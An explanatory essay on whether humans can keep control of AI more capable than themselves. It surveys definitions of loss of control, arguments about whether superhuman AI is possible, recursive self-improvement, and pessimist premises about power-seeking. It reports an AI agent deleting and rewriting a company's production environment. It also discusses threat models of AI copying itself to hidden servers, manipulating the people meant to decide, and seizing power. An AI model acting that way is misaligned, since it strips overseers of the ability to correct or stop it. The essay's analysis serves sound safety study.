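# Whether humans can retain control after AI surpasses them

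## What would it mean for humans to keep control or lose it?

The control problem in artificial intelligence (AI) is the question of whether people could still direct, correct and stop AI systems that had become more capable than people are. Governments, companies and academics now discuss it under the name "loss of control", but the question is about as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing (1951) raised it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme from Manchester. He expected thinking machines to surpass human powers before long. Because they would not die and could learn from talking to one another, he concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He pointed to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's novel of 1872, in which a people has destroyed its machines for fear that they would take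 over. Turing also mentioned that intellectuals would fear for their jobs, a separate worry that is easily confused with the fear of losing control.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), shifted the concern from a machine's power to its purpose. He wrote in 1960 that if people start a machine they cannot effectively interfere with, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Five years later the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it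 was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. But people would then be relying on the machine for the instructions for controlling it, and they could trust those instructions only if it was already docile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, names Turing, Wiener and Good as early sources of the concern.

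### What "surpass" can mean

Whether humans keep control of machines that surpass them depends a good deal on what the machines are better at. Pocket calculators surpassed people at arithmetic decades ago without anyone losing control. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a statement of research priorities sent to more than 100 conference participants for comment, defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals and grades it by breadth and height. Narrow intelligence covers one domain, such as chess. Artificial general intelligence can do most cognitive work as well as humans, which, according to the paper, implies that it is highly autonomous and can do most economically valuable remote jobs. Artificial superintelligence can do any cognitive work far beyond human level. In slightly looser common usage, superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans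 in nearly every cognitive field.

All of these compare AI with a single human, however gifted, but human power also depends on billions of people who divide up their work and maintain armies, courts and libraries. An AI system could outperform every living person at every cognitive task and still be less powerful than all of them together. Software is easy to copy, though, and a million cooperating copies would be more like a second society than a single individual.

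AI could surpass humans in a further sense, by becoming far better than all of them acting together. If AI is better only at some tasks, people can fall back on the tasks where they still lead. If it is better at nearly everything, they may still have numbers, institutions and possession of the physical world on their side. Once AI exceeds humanity as a whole, people have no advantage of ability left, and control has to rest on the AI's goals, on rights that others recognise, or on arrangements that people made earlier.

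### The owner and the manager

People often control work that others do better. Suppose a woman inherits a hotel. She cannot cook, repair the boiler or set room prices for August, so a manager does all the work. She understands part of it from reading the accounts, though she might not notice that the roof is failing. She has a veto, because she can reject a new wing, close the hotel or dismiss the manager. She also sets the goals, deciding whether the hotel should be cheap and full or quiet and expensive. Most people would say that she is in control.

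An AI that surpasses people can, more or less by definition, take over the first level, doing the work, and it will probably make the second, understanding, harder. People disagree about whether humans can keep the veto and the choice of goals without the other two. In the hotel example, the owner keeps both largely because of things other than her own abilities. If she dismissed the manager and he changed the locks, the police would remove him. The bank honours her signature and not his. She could hire another manager, and she would eventually notice if the rooms were full but the account was empty. Without these supports, she would still have the formal right to dismiss him but no power to do it.

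Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that the literature on losing control seldom establishes what control is. Their paper, *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, gives a general definition of control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion and to achieve them reliably, or "set and get goals" for short. The definition excludes foregone conclusions because the sun rises reliably and nobody controls it. It requires reliability because someone who wins the lottery does so by luck.

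They then give four conditions for control. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them. They must also be able to sense, decide and intervene repeatedly as circumstances change. Their means must have what the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which is enough capacity to respond to whatever happens in the environment. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. Finally, the goals of subordinate parts must serve the higher goals wherever the two meet. Their running example is a delivery company that doesn't steer its trucks but sets routes and bonuses, and the parcels usually arrive. If the company pays drivers for each barcode scanned at an address, a driver can scan the code and keep the parcel. The company's figures still look excellent, but the driver is in control instead of the company.

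These conditions conflict. A subordinate with more freedom can handle more surprises but can also stray further from what the company wanted, while strict rules have the opposite effect. The same conflict applies to AI, because people use a more capable system to find solutions nobody could have prescribed. Chin and colleagues also draw on a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby, which says that a good regulator needs a good model of the thing it regulates. This is a reason not to rely on the veto alone. The hotel owner needs to know enough to judge when to dismiss the manager and what would happen next, though she need not know how to cook.

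An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend, and misaligned if it doesn't. Misalignment need not involve anything sinister. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent (a system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal) that researchers trained to collect a coin which always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. According to Chin and colleagues' summary of his book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, treats alignment as the central challenge of advanced AI.

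A system can still be aligned without being under human control, or the reverse. Safeguards might contain a misaligned system that cannot defeat them. An aligned system might be impossible to stop, like a hotel manager who has the job for life and happens to share the owner's taste. The owner would get everything she wanted at first, but if she changed her mind, she could not replace the manager.

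### Survival, income and whose control it is

Chin and colleagues mark the limits of control with cases such as a comatose patient, who is alive but cannot set goals. Humanity could end up in a similar position, with people safe, healthy and numerous but without any say over what happens next. This is usually called disempowerment, the loss of humanity's influence over its own future, whether or not people survive or live well. Control does not guarantee survival either, since a nuclear war that governments chose to fight would be a catastrophe under human control.

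Income is a third matter, separate from the power to make decisions. The beneficiary of a trust receives money from it, but the trustee makes the decisions, and a bankrupt farmer can still vote. So even if people stayed rich alongside superintelligent machines, they might not decide anything, although money does buy influence. The philosopher Adam Bales, whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to obtain desirable things. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. People could be disenfranchised in this sense and still be rich.

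Human control, in the sense that matters for the long run, is people's lasting ability to set the direction of events and to correct or stop AI systems when they choose. A claim that "humans" kept control is incomplete without an account of how many people have that ability. Voters keep a government's goals near their own by threatening to remove it, and a government can also restrict its voters. Chin and colleagues point out that if AI strengthens the government, its control grows at the people's expense. In the extreme case, a small group would command an obedient superintelligence, and nearly all of humanity would be disempowered even though no AI was out of control. Everyone may also lose control at once. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the language-model use that businesses bought through programming interfaces, so a failure at those companies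 could affect many firms at the same time.

Humanity has a patchy capacity to steer its own affairs, and it stands to lose that capacity. Nobody steers the world economy, and Chin and colleagues concede that humanity has no seat of authority or explicit objectives, and that its goals emerge from billions of people and countless institutions. They cite writers who conclude that people cannot lose control they never had, and social theorists who hold that an outsider can only perturb a complex system, never command it. They reply that steering badly is still different from not steering, which seems right. Governments that agreed on little else detected the thinning of the ozone layer, decided to phase out the chemicals responsible, and did so.

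### Two definitions of loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, an AI must be capable enough to undermine human control, be inclined to use its capabilities that way, and be deployed with the access and opportunity to do so. A footnote limits the discussion to *active* loss of control, excluding the *passive* kind, in which society relies on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that human control gradually weakens. The report covers everyday malfunctions under reliability.

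Texts differ on how final a loss of control must be. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes both the previous Safety Report, which refers to "no clear path to regaining control", and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which refers to risks from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model that resisted shutdown for one afternoon could plausibly fall under the European wording, but it would not meet the Safety Report's test if engineers easily regained control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the phrase about no clear path and adds that control could be lost without an AI rebelling, since people could cause the loss by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems.

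Chin and colleagues use a much broader account of losing control, so they classify some cases differently. They report that in December 2025 an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote the environment of a cost-reporting service at Amazon Web Services, and an outage of more than 13 hours followed. They class this as a loss of control because the agent had in effect reset some of the company's goals and customers could not pursue theirs. By the Safety Report's test, it was a reliability failure because Amazon recovered.

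In an imaginary country whose courts, banks and ministries all run on obedient AI, officials could switch off any of the systems, but the institutions would then stop working. This is passive loss of control, which the Safety Report mostly sets aside. Chin and colleagues treat it as central to what can go wrong for humanity, and borrow the name "gradual disempowerment" from the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and his co-authors. The two accounts would also differ on a program that has copied itself onto servers nobody can find but hinders no one. It is permanently outside anyone's control, so it fits the letter of the Safety Report's definition, though not the severe cases the chapter concentrates on. Chin and colleagues' framework does not require control over AI systems, and they would see little loss because people could still set and achieve the goals they care about.

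The wide definition is useful because it directs attention to what people need to remain able to do. But it also counts a skid on a wet road as losing control, along with an airline chatbot promising a discount against company policy. The meanings of "plausibly" and "reliably" depend on context. As Chin and colleagues themselves insist, people learn very little from being told that control has been lost unless they know who lost it and at what level.

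Suppose a superintelligence that nobody could stop granted every human request. People would set goals and achieve them, so they would appear to be in control, but under the Safety Report's definition they would have lost it. This case is harder for Chin and colleagues. They could answer that no goal is reliably achieved if it depends on someone else's continued compliance, but they leave what counts as reliable to the context. A hotel owner who could never replace the manager would discover their lack of control the first time the two disagreed. The meaning of human control should therefore include the ability to correct or stop AI, as well as the ability to choose a direction.

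### The main answers

Writers disagree about whether people could keep control in this sense, mostly over what could secure it once AI is more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think nothing could. Russell looks to the machine's objectives. The economist Robin Hanson looks to law, as do the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who stress trade. The proposals of these three would protect people's lives and property more than they would keep people in charge. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith deny that AI can surpass humans.

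| Answer | Central premise | Held by |
|---|---|---|
| No, humans would lose control and probably their lives | Nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend, and nobody could stop it afterwards | Yudkowsky and Soares |
| Yes, unless a specific failure occurs | The danger comes from machine objectives that differ from human ones, and better design can prevent that | Russell |
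| Perhaps not, but property and law would protect people | AI systems would need a legal order for their dealings with one another, and people could share in it | Hanson |
| Perhaps not, but trade would keep the peace | Exchange with people pays AI systems better than conflict, if they can own property and make contracts | Salib and Goldstein |
| No, and no AI need seize anything | Institutions serve people largely because they depend on people, and AI removes the dependence | Kulveit and colleagues |
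| The question does not arise | Engineers cannot build a machine that matches human intelligence | Landgrebe and Smith |

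## Is AI that surpasses humans possible?

If nobody can build an AI that surpasses people, there is no need to work out how to control one. Landgrebe and Smith dismiss the question of control on these grounds, and so do several other writers, though their arguments differ widely. Some hold that no machine can match a human mind. Others think that today's methods will stall, or that very capable machines will arrive but never acquire much power. To show that humans will keep control, such an argument has to cover every route to a superhuman machine, including routes nobody has tried yet, and it has to concern abilities on which control depends.

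### Gödel's theorem and complex systems

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that for any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, there are true statements it cannot prove. For such a system F, he constructed a sentence G that in effect means "G cannot be proved in F". If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true. J. R. Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that every computer is equivalent to some such system F, but a human can see that G is true, so no computer can equal a mind. The physicist Roger Penrose extended the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate.

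A mathematician can prove only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To outdo the machine, she would have to know that F is consistent, and if F were complicated enough to match a whole human mind, she would have no obvious way to find out. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960. Gödel himself tried to apply his theorem to human thought, but according to *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019), his attempt also fails because it lacks full rigour and does not apply to the cognition of actual humans.

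Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, people would have one ability that computers lack, recognising the truth of certain sentences known as Gödel sentences. A computer could still beat them at engineering, strategy and finding ordinary proofs, and that one ability would not help people keep control of something like a power grid. Neither man ruled out every artificial mind. Lucas allowed that people might one day build something that thinks, but said it would then no longer be a machine in his sense. Penrose allowed for a device that used the missing physics.

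In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith draw on physics and biology to argue that a machine with general human-level intelligence is impossible. They describe human intelligence as a capacity of the brain and nervous system, a complex system that exchanges energy with its surroundings, changes its own structure and never quite returns to an earlier state. Computers can run only mathematical models, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that no such model captures a complex system well enough to reproduce its behaviour. In their view, statistical learning doesn't help, because it needs future cases to resemble past ones and a complex system keeps producing new kinds of case.

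Landgrebe and Smith are right about much of what they say about complex systems. Weather forecasts, for example, are unreliable three weeks ahead. But their premise that a machine must model the human system to match what people do is doubtful. Chess programs beat grandmasters without modelling a grandmaster's brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that chess is narrow and that open-ended abilities such as conversation are different, and they devoted a chapter to why machines will not master human language. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, now hold long conversations on nearly any subject. They may not understand any of it, but who directs events depends on what the systems do.

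Their conclusion is broader than most because it covers all artificial general intelligence. But it doesn't rule out a loss of control, because they accept that narrow AI can be very powerful. To rule that out, they would also have to show that no collection of narrow systems, such as one for code, one for markets and one for weapons, could outmatch people in the fields that matter for control.

### Learning from human examples

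In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that building human-like AI by training it on human data is intractable, meaning that the computation needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish it.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, each pairing a situation s with something a person did in it. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that does a little better than guessing. If B is the set of all behaviours and B_s the set of those that fit situation s, the program must satisfy

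Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

where n measures the size of the situation. The margin ε(n) may be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some power of n. Ingenia's method need not even succeed every time.

The proof works by reduction, showing that anyone who could do Ingenia's task quickly could also quickly solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard. In that problem, someone receives samples that each pair a string of bits with a single further bit. They are promised that either a short, fast program predicts the further bit perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and they must say which is true. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the samples and check whether the program it returned did better than a coin toss. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so she cannot have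 such a method.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traced the gap in the proof to two different uses of the symbol D. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction it is any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns from human behaviour might fail on some of these other distributions, in which case its existence would imply nothing about Perfect-vs-Chance. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For example, the moves in a record of human chess games obey the rules of chess, whereas an arbitrary distribution could contain the outputs of a cryptographic hash function, which engineers design to be unpredictable.

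Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out tasks that machines already do. Every step still holds if "human-like behaviour" is replaced with "labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, yet neural networks learned to classify ImageNet more than a decade ago. The same steps would also make it intractable to learn whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey. Van Rooij and colleagues have proved only that no method learns everything, which computer scientists already knew. Practical methods work because their designers build in assumptions that suit the data, as they do in convolutional networks for images. A notice about van Rooij's work on the Dutch-studies site Neerlandistiek (2024) includes this qualification when it states the theorem: "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

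The reply seems to refute the proof but not its conclusion, since, as Guerzhoy says, nobody has shown that human behaviour is tractable to learn either. But even a repaired theorem would rule out only one approach, which is to imitate people from records of what they did. A system that learns chess by playing itself, or mathematics by having a program check its proofs, doesn't need to resemble a person. In a talk abstract on the site of the Society for Mathematical Psychology, van Rooij describes the AI systems that people can build in the short run as "at best decoys" of human cognition. That may be a fair warning to psychologists, but it isn't reassuring about control, because a system that outperforms people can displace them just as well whether or not it thinks like them.

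### What language models still cannot do

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, regards language models as an engineering dead end, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds "world models", systems meant to predict events in physical surroundings and the effects of their own actions.

LeCun's latest version of the argument, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed on 30 November in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), compares the data in a language model's training text with what a child sees. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or word fragments, at about three bytes each. That makes up to roughly 100 terabytes, nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second,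 so the child has taken in about as much raw data through the eyes alone. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The number of bytes people take in is a poor measure of what they learn, though. Children born blind receive none of that visual data and grow up as intelligent as other people. The conclusion also applies less widely than it seems to, because developers already train their leading models on images and on tasks where a program scores the result. LeCun himself is trying to build human-level AI by a different route. If AMI Labs succeeded, the question of whether humans could retain control would arise again.

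Speaking in Seoul in October, LeCun also granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He denies that they are competent in the physical world. When Elon Musk announced in November that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun answered that there was still no "level 5" car, one that drives itself anywhere in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes users who pointed out that the teenager has had 17 years of training and that driverless taxis already carry passengers. LeCun is still right that robots lag far behind software. But that gap would protect human control only if a system needed its own body to act, and a system could hire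 people to do physical work for it.

Benchmark results from 2026 have weakened broader claims that language models only repeat what they have seen. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best AI score of 0.50% when it released the games in March. In July it recorded 30.16% for Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. By September GPT-6 Astra, from its competitor OpenAI, had reached 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. The same model scored 99.9% on a second harness, with memory features that OpenAI designed. The 62.7% score is the one to compare with earlier models' scores, but the higher score suggests that some of the remaining weakness lay in the surrounding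 software, which engineers can change quickly. The foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level math problems from the institute Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reissued Tier 4 with 43 problems instead of 50, but corrections on that scale cannot account for the rise.

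METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025), though METR later cut recent values by up to 20%. For Claude Mythos Preview, tested in spring 2026, METR could say only "at least 16 hours", because its tasks are too short to measure longer horizons reliably. A model that fails half the time is also far from reliable enough for a firm to let it handle accounts unsupervised. The measurements are therefore evidence that time horizons rose quickly up to spring 2026, but they don't show what has happened since.

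In 2022, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. These results are strong evidence against that forecast. They are weaker evidence against his more careful claim that success on well-defined problems doesn't carry over to messy ones. He applied that claim to the most famous result of the year.

### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

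Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is one half. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with an internal version of the company's model Claude. He wrote it in about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

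The claim has held up so far. A day later, the Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its library of verified mathematics, certified the proof as correct. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that its theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers by different programmers had accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors. One vocal critic, a physics student, claimed on the first day that the proof had a fatal flaw, but Singal reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (2026) that experts have found nothing wrong.

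Humans do not yet fully understand the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI models, still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. In early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI, has not finished his rival manuscript of some 900 pages.

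In a letter reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. He says he saw how to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and found the right place to apply them. Then, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof's correctness does not depend on anyone's word, but this division of credit rests on Alpöge's, and his employer went public that same week. Anthropic had reported earlier that Claude, when asked to resolve the hypothesis, failed but found a lesser new result along the way.

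Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result amazing but denies that it points to general intelligence. An exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, and it relied on Lean and on more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written into Mathlib by hand. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. He likens the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which used brute force and did not generalise. The brute-force comparison is already dated. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the proof that also passed Rubinstein's checks. It had about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, and this reduction took only five days, so the original was long mainly because nobody had tidied it.

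Marcus's point about checking is harder to answer. Yudkowsky, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) leaves open whether the proof is an early sign of superintelligence or whether AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The speed surprised people. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about 2050.

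This work weakens the idea that only humans can do deep mathematics, though it doesn't refute Gödel or Lucas, since Alpöge and Claude worked inside a formal system and proved something provable there. Like the owner in the hotel example, Alpöge chose the goal and could have stopped the work at any time, but Claude did much of the labour, and Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand all of it. He could still accept the result because a simple, reliable program could check it, whereas few hotel owners have a checker like that for their manager.

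### AI that improves AI

Good's ultraintelligent machine was dangerous partly because it could design its successor. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that this process, recursive self-improvement, would lead to runaway growth in intelligence. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence and that its defenders have offered little. Ideas get harder to find as a field matures. For example, chip makers now need about 18 times as many researchers to double the density of their chips as they did in the early 1970s. Any step that AI cannot speed up will hold back the rest, and energy and materials run short. Intelligence also seems to grow much more slowly than the resources that go into it. In chess programs, exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady gains in playing strength.

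Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling its ability doubles the research effort. If each doubling of ability needs three times the effort of the last, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows down. If each needs only one and a half times the effort, it takes three quarters of the time, and in theory an endless series of doublings would fit into four times the length of the first. The dividing line is a factor of two. Thorstad's chip figure is well below that, which counts against his argument, since an eighteenfold rise in effort over some twenty doublings is only about 15% more for each. Diminishing returns of that size are a lesser obstacle than bottlenecks. They would not stop the loop by themselves if denser chips yielded proportionately more research, though Thorstad's last objection denies that they do.

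The laboratories' own reports suggest that such a loop may be beginning. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and the estimate comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction.

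These claims come from companies describing their own products, and AI can do a large share of the work without making it much faster. If AI did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work as a whole would go about a third faster. A person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, which is consistent with a bottleneck later in the process.

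Epoch's index of general capability has risen about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, faster than before, but with no further acceleration in 2026. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), also reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. So far the evidence favours Thorstad's scepticism about an intelligence explosion. But relying on that for long would be rash, because the share of research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in half a year, and a feedback loop of this kind would look unremarkable in its early stages.

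Even if his view remains correct, it rules out only a sudden route to superintelligence. AI could still surpass humans at a steady pace. People would then have more time to notice and correct problems, and whether they kept control would depend on how they used that time.

### Capable without being powerful

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject superintelligence as a useful concept, and their argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. They argue that the concept treats intelligence as a single scale and overlooks what matters, which is power, or the ability to change one's surroundings. Human brains have barely changed in thousands of years, but tools and institutions have enormously increased human power. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think it should be compared with people who use AI.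 They also think that few real tasks leave as much room to outperform humans as chess does.

Narayanan and Kapoor see two steps between a capable system and a loss of control. The system has to acquire power and then use it against people. Those who fear superintelligence mostly treat the first step as unstoppable and try to prevent the second by giving the machine good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead stop capability from turning into power, using limited permissions, audits, monitoring and fail-safes. They expect human work to consist increasingly of specifying and supervising what AI does.

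They argue that time favors their view because useful technology spreads slowly. Factory owners took about forty years to gain much from electricity, since they first had to rebuild their factories around it. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Companies must find uses for a new method, prove it safe, retrain staff and satisfy regulators. A more capable model shortens few of these steps.

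Neither benchmark scores nor the Riemann proof weakens the argument for slow diffusion. A firm that would not let Claude sign contracts in October had no new reason to let it do so in December. But the AI laboratories are an exception, and theirs is the industry where delay matters most for recursive self-improvement. At Anthropic, Claude's share of merged code rose from a few per cent to more than 80% in little over a year. The company had no regulator to satisfy and a strong commercial reason to hurry.

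Slow diffusion also only postpones the transfer of power. For human control to last, firms and governments would have to keep withholding power from systems that could use it better than they can, even while competitors granted it. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to expect caution in hospitals and aviation, where mistakes are visible and someone is liable. They give fewer reasons to expect it from a trading firm or an army that is losing to a faster opponent.

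## Why might a more capable AI end up in charge?

Narayanan and Kapoor want people to stop capable AI from becoming powerful. Pessimists doubt that anyone could do so for long, because they expect a sufficiently capable system to gain power whether or not people grant it. Their argument comes in many versions, but most rely on five premises:

1. Capability brings power.
2. Very capable AI systems will be agents that pursue goals.
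3. For most goals, an agent does better if it survives and gains resources.
4. Training will not give AI systems goals that match human goals closely enough.
5. People will be unable to correct the first serious failure.

If all five are true, a superintelligence would seek, gain and keep power for purposes people don't share. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith assigns a probability to each step of a similar argument and considers its conclusion far from certain.

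### From capability to power

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compares humanity's prospects with the position of gorillas, and Stuart Russell does the same in *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends mainly on what people do about forests, mines and poaching. People gained this power because they pursued their own goals more effectively and wanted land where gorillas lived. They didn't need to set out to subdue the gorillas.

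Russell asked in an interview with NDTV: "How do you retain power forever over entities more powerful than human beings?" He finds it extremely difficult to think of a positive answer. "Forever" is a high standard. If safeguards had a 1% chance of failing each year, people would have only about a 37% chance of still being in control after a century. But the question also presupposes that the machines are more powerful, and it is disputed whether greater intelligence would make them so. The comparison with gorillas is also imperfect, because gorillas did not design or train humans and had no switch to turn them off.

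Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, disputes the usual view that humans dominate other species because of individual intelligence. (X-risk is existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that other people accumulated and from the banks and networks through which he deals with them. An AI somewhat cleverer than any person might therefore resemble another gifted employee. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

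Grace partly answers her own objection. She expects AI systems, which can read most of what people have written down, to get more from it than people do and to coordinate better. Humans gained power over gorillas as a society, and cooperating AI copies could form a society too. Her objection still partly holds, because power also takes money, legal standing and other people's trust. People could deny AI systems all of these for a while, though they would lose something by doing so.

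AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, whose main author is also Grace, describes two ways AI systems could gain control despite such a denial. People may hand over decisions wherever competence matters, and AI systems may gain control of other decisions by manipulating the people who were supposed to make them. The page's main counterargument is that people are not usually disempowered by owning software far more capable than they are. Chess programs, for example, don't take over their owners' affairs. But they have no aims beyond the game, so their harmlessness is little evidence about systems that do.

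### Does a capable system need goals?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, thinks goals are unavoidable and sets out its full case in *The Problem* (2024). Companies want goal-oriented systems because they are useful, but MIRI's deeper reason is that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. To get a factory built, for instance, a system has to notice that a supplier has gone bankrupt, find another one and keep the project on course through many similar surprises. A system that does this reliably behaves as though it wants the factory.

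Grace replies that "goal-directed" can describe anything from a thermostat to a utility maximiser, which ranks every possible outcome and always takes the action with the best expected result. To keep a room at 68 degrees, a utility maximiser might upgrade the house, fund research and eventually build a mining empire. Systems between these extremes could do a job well without searching for strange new ways of doing it. Grace imagines a household robot that tidies up perfectly well by following a vast number of if-then rules. Buyers might even prefer this kind of system, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unpredictable means.

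She also points out that gathering power is worthwhile only for long-term goals. For example, a player who cares about winning her current timed chess game should not spend the time gathering resources that would help her play better chess.

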